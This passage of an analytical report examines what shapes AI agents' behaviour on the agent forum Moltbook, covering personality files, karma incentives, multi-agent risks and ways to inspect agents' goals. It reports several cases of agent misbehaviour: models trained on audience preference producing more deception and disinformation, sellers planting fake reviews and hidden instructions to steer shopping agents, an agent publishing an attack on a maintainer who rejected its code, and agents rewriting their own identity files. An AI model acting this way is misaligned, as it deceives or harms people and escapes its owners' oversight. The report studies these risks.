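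| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The researchers conclude that the personality file influences length and style most. Mean length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the four personalities.

Oracle accounts for most of that range. Without it, the personality agents range from 84 to 261 words, a factor of about three, while the five models, including the control's, range from 92 to 216 words, a factor of 2.3. Oracle's file has a direct instruction about length, "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", and another never to ask questions. Its nine-word average and complete lack of questions show that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed specific instructions, but they are weaker evidence that a general description of character would have as much effect.

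The operating rules for Ghost and Sentinel both included an instruction to prefer short, measured responses. Together they averaged 89 words, while Maverick and Drifter, which had no such instruction, averaged 78. A preference for short replies among a dozen other rules evidently did not have the effect of Oracle's much more specific demand. This fits the view of Zerhoudi and colleagues that precise instructions work better than general ones, although both instructions here were written as advice rather than as checklist steps.

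### Where the comparison is weak

The researchers ran only one agent per condition. Two agents with identical files could read different posts on their first day, get into different conversations and write differently for the rest of the week. Without a second Oracle or Ghost, nobody can tell how much of a difference comes from the configuration. The 400 visits do not solve this, because they all belong to the same agent with the same history. Chance is unlikely to explain Oracle's difference from the rest, but it may explain Sentinel's difference from Ghost.

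Ghost, which had no memory, wrote in eleven submolts, more than any other agent, even though it was instructed to be cautious about joining new ones. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* suggests that an agent without memory forms no habits, so it explores more. But Drifter, which also had no memory, wrote in only five submolts, while Maverick, its counterpart with memory, wrote in eight. Removing memory went with more exploration in one pair and less in the other, so the differences could be due to chance.

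The researchers deleted the memory files of Ghost and Drifter, but the two agents may still have had some memory of previous visits. OpenClaw kept a continuous session for each agent between visits, and until the software compressed an older part of the session, the model could still have had those visits in its context.

The prompts that started each visit also differed between groups. The control and personality agents were told every time to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". The rules agents received an equivalent reminder about AGENTS.md, while the model agents were told only to engage with the platform. An ordinary OpenClaw agent has its personality file in context but is not normally reminded to act on it at each heartbeat, so the file may have less effect in everyday use than it did here.

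This also complicates comparisons with the control. All four model agents used more phrases of disagreement than the control, and all four rules agents used fewer. But the reminder changed along with the model or the rules, so either change could explain these differences. Comparisons within a group are safer. The two Claude models wrote roughly twice as much as GPT 5.4 with the same files and prompt, which suggests a learned tendency, though comparisons between single agents are uncertain.

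The agents were not fully separate either. The published examples include a conversation between the Sonnet and GPT agents, so one agent's behaviour could have affected the other's. A better version of the experiment would run several copies of each agent with the same prompt and keep them from answering one another.

### Why public profiles predict so little

A personality file can change an agent's writing substantially, but two studies found that agents' posts rarely match their public profiles. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a submolt that matched the topic of their bio, the short description on their profile. Feng and colleagues found that only 5.83 percent of posts and 11.03 percent of comments matched the agent's stated persona, meaning its public description.

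These results are compatible with the Columbia experiment because the bio and the personality file are different texts. Luo, Zhang and colleagues note in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) that the bio is optional. An owner can enter "a helpful AI assistant" as the bio but write three pages about medieval history in the personality file, SOUL.md. An agent that then posts about castles is following its instructions, even though its posts don't match its bio.

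Bios are also little help in predicting how one agent will differ from another, because most share a theme. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 percent of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18 percent as helpers or assistants.

Li and colleagues, in their study of recommendations on Moltbook, point out that none of OpenClaw's private files requires an owner to state what content the agent prefers. *When Agents Talk* therefore goes too far in saying that the human creator determines which topics an agent engages with, though it acknowledges that some owners leave their agents considerable freedom. The Columbia personality files mostly describe a manner of speaking, so Oracle could follow its file perfectly in any submolt and still fail a test based on topics.

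The researchers' measure of a match also lowers the results. The 97.9 percent figure depends on where an agent posts, and most agents use only one submolt, often m/general. An agent whose bio is about chess would not count as matching if it posted about chess in m/general.

Feng and colleagues instead measured how similar in meaning each agent's description was to its posts and comments. They then shuffled the texts among agents to see how similar random pairings would be. A text counted as a match only if it scored higher than 95 percent of those pairings, so about 5 percent would match by chance. The match rate for posts was barely above that, and the rate for comments was about twice as high.

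They tested only descriptions of at least 50 characters, which 22.2 percent of agents had. They included every post by these agents, even token messages, which cannot resemble any ordinary description of a persona. If half of the tested posts were token messages, nearly 12 percent of the others would have matched, about the same as for comments. The link between profile and conduct would still be weak, but posts would no longer look unrelated to profiles.

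### Traces of the owner

An agent's owner may be a better guide to its posts than the agent's bio is. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents that posted in Moltbook's first week with their owners' accounts on X. They compared the two sets of posts on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users.

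Zerhoudi and colleagues report instead that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity. They found an overlap of only 1.9 percent between how owners and agents describe themselves. Owners used words such as "founder" and "crypto", while agents used words such as "helpful". The two findings do not conflict, because an agent can describe itself as an assistant and still write about its owner's interests. The samples also differ. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 71 percent of owners had neither a picture nor a bio on X, whereas Luo and colleagues included only owners who had posted something besides the code that claims an agent.

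The resemblance also appeared in agents with no bio. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, from conversations and the files on the owners' computers. But an agent without a bio can still have a detailed SOUL.md, so this does not rule out deliberate configuration. The resemblance would also appear if owners wrote their agents' posts themselves.

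The dates also don't rule out influence from agents to owners, although the study claims they do. It says that the owners' posts on X all predate their agents, but according to its description of the data, the researchers took up to ten recent posts per owner without excluding later ones. Moltbook was a major topic on X that week. Some owners were probably posting about AI agents because they had just set one up, which would make them resemble an agent that posts about AI.

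Personal details are more direct evidence that private context reaches the forum. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 percent of agents had posted sensitive information about their owners that was not in their public profiles, such as their occupation, health or finances. If the details are accurate, an agent must have got them from its owner, its files or its owner's computer, rather than from the model's training or other agents on the feed.

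### Which behaviour each layer explains

Each layer seems to affect a different part of what an agent does.

| Layer | What it best explains | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits enforced by Moltbook's server | How much an agent can publish | Strong that they bind: Columbia's agents produced nothing once they reached them. The effect on the whole site is unclear |
| Moltbook's checklist and examples | When an agent visits, which actions it takes, where it posts by default | Moderate: the mechanism is clear, but the measured effects overlap with other events |
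| Personality file | Length, tone and readiness to disagree | Moderate: large differences in an experiment, but one agent per file and a reminder at each visit |
| Operating rules | Possibly how widely an agent explores | Weak: small or inconsistent differences |
| Underlying model | Length and style where the files leave them open | Moderate: clear differences with the same files, but one agent per model |
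| Owner's private context | Some topics and personal details | Moderate for personal details, weaker for habits |
| Posts by other agents | Subject and tone within a thread | Weak on Moltbook, stronger in laboratory games |

The table cannot be used to rank the layers by overall importance, because the size of an effect depends on how different the alternatives are. Personality will appear to matter a great deal in an experiment that compares Oracle with Explainer, but it might hardly seem to matter in one that compares two slightly different versions of the default file. A comparison of two similar models could make the model look equally unimportant.

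The layers can also conflict. The shared checklist told every Columbia agent to comment during each visit, while Oracle's personality file called for one post or comment per long session. The study measured the length and style of Oracle's writing but not its frequency, so it does not show which instruction Oracle followed. Another model might have resolved the conflict differently. The study tested the four personalities only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other models only with the default personality, so an owner who changes both cannot assume the two effects simply add up.

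## What do the incentives reward, and do agents respond to them?

Karma is the only reward Moltbook gives agents, and they cannot spend it. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that there is "no reward, no token, no functional motive for participation". That may be true for the agents, but their owners and the platform operator can gain from their posts.

Owners can gain attention. Li, Ma and colleagues ranked agents by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others in the network. FinallyOffline, which describes itself as an independent cultural publication, came first, and Editor-in-Chief, which speaks for the same publication, came third. Owners can also hope to make money. Another highly ranked agent offered to help others launch tokens, and TipJarBot offered tips in a currency called MOLT. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on Moltbook and confirmed that 3,529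 had a history of transactions, though this does not show that any of the money came through the site.

The platform operator gains from growth. The home page reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* advertises more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. These totals presumably made the site more attractive to Meta, and useless posts raise them as much as good ones do. The operator's interest in growth can therefore conflict with readers' interest in good posts, at least until spam drives visitors away.

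### What karma measures

Moltbook's home page has a karma leaderboard, and its feeds rank posts by score, so votes can make an agent more visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median agent had 1 karma, while a few accounts with very large totals raised the mean to 29. The top account had about 235,000 karma and only four posts.

Votes on those posts cannot explain its karma total. The most upvoted post in the data had 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. The rest may have come from comments, deleted posts or someone changing the database while it was unsecured. Feng and colleagues report karma of up to 14.6 million, more than three times the 4.0 million upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on all posts and comments over 40 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the top accounts' karma "externally allocated", but they do not say who allocated it.

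These outliers may also explain why two studies disagree about whether karma and follower counts are correlated. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* finds a correlation of 0.43 and treats karma as a sign of trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues find a correlation of 0.001. A few accounts with huge karma and few followers can bring the correlation close to zero, so the result depends on whether the sample includes them. Even a correlation of 0.43 would not show that karma reflects trust, because an agent that is often seen may collect both votes and followers.

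It is also unclear whether votes reward better writing. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes does not affect its votes, because upvotes barely correlated with a post's length (0.063) or the presence of a link (0.018). But length and links are weak measures of quality. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* compared topics and found that posts on philosophical questions received 1.58 times as many upvotes after adjusting for the number of comments. The differences were larger for comments, with philosophical posts receiving about 3.3 times as many and posts on scientific and technical subjects about 2.2 times as many.

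Agents can attract attention without winning approval. Those with negative karma received a response to 49.6 percent of their posts, with an average of 63 comments, whereas the whole site averaged about five comments per post. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that these accounts provoke waves of automated comments. An owner who only wants attention therefore has little reason to avoid downvotes.

### Three ways a reward could change behaviour

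A score can affect an agent only if it reaches the text the model reads, the person who writes the agent's files, or the process that trains the model.

| Route | What changes | Evidence from live platforms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads its score | The text in the model's context, and its memory files if it saves the result | Agents can see votes, and some profiles mention karma as a goal. An effect on behaviour is unproven |
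| The owner keeps or edits what succeeds | The agent's files, or which agents continue to run | Some owners have products to promote and so a reason to do this, but their edits are private |
| A developer trains the model on engagement | The model's learned tendencies | None of the Moltbook studies documents this |

The first route depends on the agent's written objectives. One profile collected by Li, Ma and colleagues describes the agent as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". An agent with that goal in its files has a reason to look for what wins votes, while an agent on OpenClaw's default files may read the same score and do nothing with it. *Learning to Make Friends*, a 2025 simulation, gave agents a goal through explicit rewards for interacting with others, finding information and presenting themselves well, with the last based on likes and dislikes. The paper reports that without explicit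 rewards, agents tended to fall back on purely greedy actions, with little of the variety seen among people.

The second route can change a whole site without changing any single agent. Suppose an owner runs ten agents with different personality files and after a week keeps only the two with the most karma. Posts from that owner's agents will then be more popular on average, which would look like learning from outside, even though the two remaining agents write exactly as before. Researchers could test for this kind of selection by checking whether low-scoring agents stop posting sooner than equally active high-scoring ones.

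Training is slower but affects more agents, because it changes every agent that runs on the model. Public collections of Moltbook data already include votes on posts and comments, so anyone could train a model on the ones that scored well.

### Do agents post more after a success?

Feng and colleagues say that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they found the post with the highest score and calculated

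r = posts after the highest-scoring post / all posts

They interpret a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the agent became more active after its success. They then ranked about 45,000 agents by karma and averaged the ratio over groups of 100 adjacent agents. The average fell from about 0.60 for agents with the most karma to about 0.35 for those with 5 karma. Below 5 karma, it fluctuated too much to interpret. They conclude that rewards increase posting, especially among popular agents.

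The ratio counts posts but doesn't account for how long the agent took to publish them. Suppose an agent publishes one post a day for ten days, and its second post gets the most votes because more agents were on the site that day. Eight of its ten posts come after the peak, so it scores 0.8 even though its rate of posting never changed.

The threshold of 0.5 is also wrong for agents with few posts. If votes have no effect and each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most popular, the average ratio is

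average r = (n − 1) / 2n

This gives 0.25 for an agent with two posts, 0.375 for one with four and 0.45 for one with ten. An average of 0.35 is therefore about what chance would produce if agents had three or four posts each. Agents with low karma tend to have posted less, so their ratios would be lower even if no agent had ever read its score. By the researchers' threshold, an average below 0.5 would mean that many agents posted less after their success.

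The 0.60 among the most popular agents does need another explanation, because random timing cannot produce an average above 0.5. Their best posts must have come early, which is likely on a site whose audience shrank within weeks. The token flood of 9 February could also have added hundreds of later posts to some accounts. Comparing posts per day before and after the peak would remove the first problem, because the agent in the example would have the same rate in both periods.

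### Do they drift from their persona?

The second result is that agents' posts tended to match their profile descriptions less closely after their highest-scoring post. Feng and colleagues again measured this similarity, this time for 9,214 agents with at least three posts, one or more of them upvoted. The average fell from 0.345 before the highest-scoring post to 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71 percent of the agents. The fall was more common among agents with higher scores.

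The researchers attribute this to the reward, but they had no comparison group of agents without a success. Some decline would have occurred anyway as agents moved on from introducing themselves. Token posts could also have caused much of it, since the researchers do not describe removing them from this comparison. If token posts each had a similarity of 0.1 to the typical description, a rise in their share from zero to 36 percent would account for the whole decline.

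*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) examines what authors on Reddit and Moltbook do after another user challenges them, and shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. On Reddit, the challenged authors' measures were already rising before the first challenge, so at least part of the apparent effect came from differences in who gets challenged. For Moltbook, the study matched 234 challenged authors with 234 similar authors. A matched comparison would improve the persona result too, by pairing each agent that had a popular post with an agent of the same age and activity whose posts had all received ordinary scores.

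Li, Li and Zhou tested the effect of votes more directly. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. For each group, they checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the three highest-scoring posts and away from the three lowest-scoring ones. They then repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts. The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, both centred on zero.

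This is evidence against the idea that rewards caused agents to drift from their personas. If votes were moving an agent away from its description, they should have moved it towards the kind of post that won votes. But the test is weak where votes are scarce, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of posts had no upvotes. If seven posts in a group of ten have a score of zero, the choice of the three "lowest" is arbitrary, and an agent could have learned little from its scores. The test also covers only what agents write, so it doesn't show whether votes make them post more often.

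### What a causal test would look like

Researchers studying people have solved this problem by giving out rewards at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots. Some recipients were told the award was for their logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, and others that they had won a random draw. The awards encouraged direct communication between users, but the researchers see signs that people may be resilient to such simple attempts to change their behaviour.

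A random upvote may encourage the author, or it may move the post up the feed, where more readers will answer it. *Good Question!* (2026) tried to separate these two effects among people who post questions and answers online. Positive feedback made a question more likely to receive an answer. The study estimates that those extra answers could account for around 20 percent of the increase in later questions and perhaps two-thirds of the increase in later answers, and it calls both estimates generous.

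Experiments with simulated agents have come close to a causal test of whether agents respond to likes and reshares. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) varied how many posts each agent saw and what its prompt said about other users' behaviour. But agents in every condition saw like and reshare counts, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of those counts.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) varied the initial score of a comment in favour of longer library hours during exams, setting it to −1, 0 or +1. Simulated readers could upvote the comment, downvote it or abstain. Every reader upvoted it in every condition, which left final scores of 11, 12 and 13. The model could state that an initial upvote should attract more upvotes, but the initial upvote could not increase their number here because every reader upvoted even without it.

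Agents on Moltbook behave in the opposite way, since 97.3 percent of comments there have no upvotes. The difference probably comes more from the task than from the agents' opinions. A reader in the simulation is given one comment and a vote to decide on, whereas an agent on Moltbook has to choose voting over many other possible actions. A laboratory result about voting may therefore be weak evidence about a live site unless the agents receive similar instructions.

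In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) let agents' votes determine what other agents saw. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran 448 trials with seven small open-weight models. In each trial, twelve agents with different personas and opinions wrote short posts about a platform policy over six rounds and voted on each other's posts. In one condition, each agent saw the previous round's five most-liked posts. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic.

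The feed made the final posts slightly more alike in wording. Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.008 with the four smallest models and by 0.011 with the three larger ones. Fewer agents with the minority opinion kept it when they saw the feed, but that result was clear only with the smaller models. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of seeing any posts. A third group that saw five unranked posts would separate the two.

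Moltbook's operator could run the missing test on real agents by showing a few extra upvotes to randomly chosen authors while leaving their posts' positions in the feed unchanged. If those agents then posted more or repeated the same themes more often than the others, the displayed score would be the cause. Some of the change might still come from owners who saw the score and edited their agents' files. Including agents whose owners had agreed not to edit the files would help separate the owners' influence from the agents' own response.

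### Why exaggeration can win

Votes and sales also put agents in competition, which can favour exaggeration even when every competitor would be better off if none exaggerated. Suppose two agents, A and B, promote rival products to the same audience, and each can describe its product honestly or exaggerate. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
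|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A exaggerates** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is honest, A gains 7 by exaggerating and 5 by being honest. If B exaggerates, A gains 3 by exaggerating and 2 by being honest. Exaggerating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both exaggerate and gain 3 each, although each would have gained 5 if both had been honest.

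Agents can come to exaggerate without anyone intending it. An owner who runs an honest agent and an exaggerating one, and keeps whichever gets more attention, will keep the exaggerating one. A developer who trains a model on successful promotions will produce a model that exaggerates.

A penalty can make honesty the better choice. Exaggerating raises an agent's payoff by 2 if its rival is honest and by 1 if its rival exaggerates, so an expected penalty of more than 2 is enough in either case. If a platform operator catches one exaggeration in ten, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 20.

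Repeated meetings can also make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each agent stays honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates forever. If each meeting has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, a pair can expect two meetings in total. Staying honest earns an agent 5 per meeting, or 10 in total. Exaggerating from the start earns 7 in the first meeting and an expected 3 afterwards, also 10. Honesty is the better choice if the chance of meeting again is above one half and both agents remember what happened. On Moltbook, few agents meet twice, so that chance will often be too low.

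### How groups of agents fail

The promotion game is one of several ways agents can together do harm that none would do alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want compatible outcomes but fail to achieve them. In conflict, their goals differ and the competition leaves them or others worse off, as in the promotion game. In collusion, agents cooperate where people depend on them to compete.

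The report also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. All of them can apply to a social platform or a marketplace.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent cannot check a seller's claims |
| Network effects | A false claim spreads through a few widely read accounts |
| Selection pressures | Owners keep the agents that attract the most attention |
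| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's posts faster than a person can intervene |
| Commitment and trust | An agent cannot credibly promise to stay honest |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues something that none of its members was set up to pursue |
| Multi-agent security | One agent hides instructions in text that others will read |

Two experiments from October 2025 provide detailed evidence on selection pressures and information asymmetries.

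### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on whatever an audience prefers. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training worked as follows:

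1. The model writes two messages about the same source text, each after some written reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read both and choose one.
3. The researchers keep the message that most of them prefer, together with its reasoning, and discard the other.
4. They train the model to produce the messages and reasoning they kept.

In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. The researchers then had GPT-4o check the new messages for harmful content such as false claims, including claims the source text did not support. The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

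The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After Qwen was trained with text feedback, its posts beat the original model's in 57.5 percent of comparisons. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent (from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024). In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

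El and Zou correctly describe this as a rise of 188.6 percent, but that figure doesn't show how rare the problem remained. Llama's posts also became more popular on the same task, but disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. So in this task, becoming more popular did not always require more false claims.

Two of the comparisons in the paper's abstract combine results from different models or training methods.

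| Task | In the abstract | Results that belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% gain with 14.0% more deception | Llama with text feedback: 5.9-point gain, 14.0% more. Llama with basic training: 6.3-point gain, 5.7% more |
| Elections | 4.9% gain with 22.3% more disinformation | Llama with text feedback: 4.9-point gain, 26.2% more. Qwen with basic training: 2.4-point gain, 22.3% more |
| Social media | 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen with text feedback: 7.5-point gain, 188.6% more |

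The gains are percentage points above an even split of the audience's choices. In the correct pairs, harm still rises with popularity in all three tasks. But some of the increases are too small to rely on. Llama's rate of deceptive sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches.

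El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The models again became more popular. Deceptive sales pitches rose by an average of 18.0 percent and populist language by 19.3 percent. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effect on deceptive sales pitches and populist language therefore seems more general than the effect on disinformation.

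The popularity gains seem to carry over to real people, at least in sales. When people compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). The trained model may also have written better honest pitches, so this does not show that people preferred the deceptive ones.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from selecting popular messages, because training a small model on its own output might make it less accurate whichever messages the researchers kept. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would provide a baseline. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things that are not in the prompt, might punish invented claims more than a simulated audience does.

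### Agents that buy and sell

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

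The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business offers everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average and a place with live music. A restaurant that offers both and charges $10 gives a gain of $12. One that charges $9 but has no live music gives a loss of $9.

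When search gave them the three best matches, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for all customers. The total was lower with an ordinary text search, where assistants had to write their own queries and sort through the results.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. This is close to miscoordination, because customers and suitable restaurants often failed to find each other although both would have benefited.

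Bansal and colleagues suggest that assistants contact too many unsuitable businesses and then accept one of the first offers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw. The researchers also suggest that a longer list may lead some models to contact the wrong businesses.

Bansal and colleagues report that assistants preferred early offers so strongly that answering quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If assistants choose this way, they reward sellers for speed, and an owner who wants more orders has reason to spend money on a faster agent before improving the food.

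The researchers also gave some restaurants misleading descriptions, with fake Michelin listings, invented customer reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or hidden instructions to choose that restaurant first. They report vulnerabilities across models. These are the same choices as in the promotion game, except that the audience is made up of agents. A seller that knows which model its customers use could tailor its claims to that model's weaknesses.

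The market was simpler than a real one, with synthetic businesses and customers and no reviews, ratings or refunds that could make a dishonest seller lose future business. The models are also a year or more old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The result about speed is still a warning for designers, because any marketplace that delivers offers one at a time lets an agent stop at the first one.

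### When cooperation is the problem

Collusion can have the same payoffs as the promotion game, with keeping prices high in place of honesty and undercutting in place of exaggeration. Two sellers gain 5 each if both keep prices high and 3 each if both undercut. Customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

Agents that remember each other and expect to meet again can keep promotion honest, but they can also keep prices high. A platform operator that gives agents permanent identities and better memories would therefore have to watch for price-fixing.

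Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two language-model agents colluded. In a live market, it would be hard to show that the agents had reached an understanding. Two sellers that run on the same underlying model may set similar prices because they reason alike, without exchanging messages or responding to each other. A test would need to lower one seller's price and see whether the other retaliates.

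On Moltbook, the closest thing to collusion is trading votes, as in the "Karma for Karma" posts that Ning Li found. If one owner runs all the accounts, though, that person is pretending to be a crowd rather than colluding with anyone.

Usman and Williamson tested whether hostile accounts benefit from looking like a crowd. In one condition, a single hostile account argued for one side of a policy. In the other, four accounts made the same argument, each in its own words. In both conditions, every ordinary agent saw one hostile post per round, for a total of 60 views per trial.

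Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, they moved opinions 0.057 further with the smaller models and 0.040 less with the larger ones, and neither difference was clearly different from zero. Usman and Williamson stress that coordination may still be dangerous, because real campaigns can use extra accounts to reach more readers. On a site that ranks by votes, extra accounts could also upvote each other's posts. The experiment deliberately removed that advantage by fixing the number of views.

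### Changing the reward

Platform operators can change what agents gain or how much a given gain affects what others see. Researchers have tested the second option more often, mostly in simulations.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, created 13,835 agents to represent human users of different ages, sexes and levels of education. They tested three ways of exposing these agents to more verified news: adding more of it to the feed, moving it higher up, and having celebrities recommend it. Moving it up appeared to work best. This result is a prediction about human users. Agents that act for themselves on Moltbook might respond differently, particularly if they read the whole feed on each visit and its order matters less to them.

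In Magentic Marketplace, showing fewer results helped, and showing only good matches helped more. A platform could also remove the reward for being first by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues designed their marketplace so that researchers can add reviews, ratings and refunds, each of which would give sellers something to lose.

Rules in a prompt seem to do little to counteract training. Most of the models in El and Zou's experiment produced more misleading content after training, even though they were instructed to be truthful. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful content during training and suppressing it, but warn that no single check will catch everything. Model providers can also refuse to train models for certain purposes. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election content, but the researchers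 found no comparable restriction for sales or social media engagement.

On Moltbook, the obvious penalty for a misleading post is a downvote, but downvotes are currently too rare to be much of a deterrent. In 40 days, agents cast 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes on 1.3 million posts. Giving each downvote more weight would make exaggeration riskier, but it would also let an owner with a few dozen agents bury a competitor's honest post.

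## How can an agent's objectives be inspected?

To find out what an agent is trying to do, an inspector can read its instruction files, run experiments on its behaviour, audit its underlying model, or read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. People who only watch Moltbook have little of the access these methods require.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
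| Reading instruction files | The owner's private files, plus the public files of platforms and skills | Written objectives |
| Inferring goals from conduct | Public posts and, to test an explanation, control over the agent or the site | Which conditions change the behaviour |
| Auditing the underlying model | A way to question the model and, for some tools, its weights (the numbers that training sets) | Learned tendencies |
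| Reading reasoning traces | The agent's private logs | What the model wrote down before acting |

To learn a purpose that an owner never wrote down, an inspector has to ask the owner.

### Reading the instruction files

Suppose the maker of a diary app called Daybook runs an agent named Wren on Moltbook. Wren's files might contain these invented lines, modelled on real ones:

| File | Line | Does it state a goal? |
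|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | You are Wren, a thoughtful night owl. | No, it sets a character |
| SOUL.md | Have opinions and state them plainly. | No, it sets a manner |
| SOUL.md | Help people keep a record of their lives. | Yes |
| SOUL.md | When someone brings up memory, mention Daybook. | Yes: promoting the owner's product |
| SOUL.md | Keep private things private. | No, it sets a limit |
| SOUL.md | Update this file as you learn who you are. | No, but it lets Wren change its goals |
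| HEARTBEAT.md | Every 30 minutes, fetch Moltbook's heartbeat.md and follow it. | No, but it brings in any goals in Moltbook's file |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Reply to comments on your posts. | No, it sets a task |
| HEARTBEAT.md | See which of your posts got the most upvotes and write more like them. | Yes: gaining karma |

A search for the word "karma" would miss the last line, so the inspector has to consider what each line would lead the agent to do. The inspector also has to read Moltbook's checklist, because Wren follows it on every visit.

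Moltbook's files are public, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare archived copies. An inspector needs the owner's permission to read a personality file, and has to trust that the owner has handed over the version the agent was using.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Scott Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the personality file of an agent that did harm. Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent, an OpenClaw instance called MJ Rathbun, submitted to the Python library matplotlib. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and shared the file.

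Rathbun's file contained no instruction to attack anyone. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and support free speech. An inspector looking for a harmful goal would have found none. Comparing the file with OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is more informative, because the template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody requested, and Rathbun's file does not. Nobody can tell whether that instruction would have stopped the post, but an inspector can look for omissions like this.

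Shambaugh warns that the owner cannot be verified and may have made the file up. The agent had also published a copy of its file, which matched the owner's except that the last several lines were missing. In the owner's copy, the last lines invite the agent to edit the file.

### Files that agents edit

OpenClaw's template ends with an invitation for the agent to change the file: "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the model may not follow it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, describes agents that update their memory and identity files by themselves as they learn from interactions. These edits carry over to later sessions, so an inspection can be out of date within hours.

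Rathbun's owner did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. Shambaugh sets out evidence that the agent wrote part of the file. Many lines read like AI writing, the owner claims to have sent little more than replies of five to ten words, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. But other lines contain spelling mistakes and sound like a person, and the owner has a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh thinks the agent and the owner both contributed. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack.

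A dated copy of every version would have shown when each line appeared. Shapira and colleagues published a visual record of the edits to the files of one of their agents, Ash. Without such a record, other parts of a system can go on relying on a description that no longer fits. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents software for running several personal agents together, gives the example of an agent named "code-reviewer" whose personality file has drifted towards that of a general assistant. The software can't detect the drift, and the coordinating program still sends the agent code to review because its name hasn't changed.

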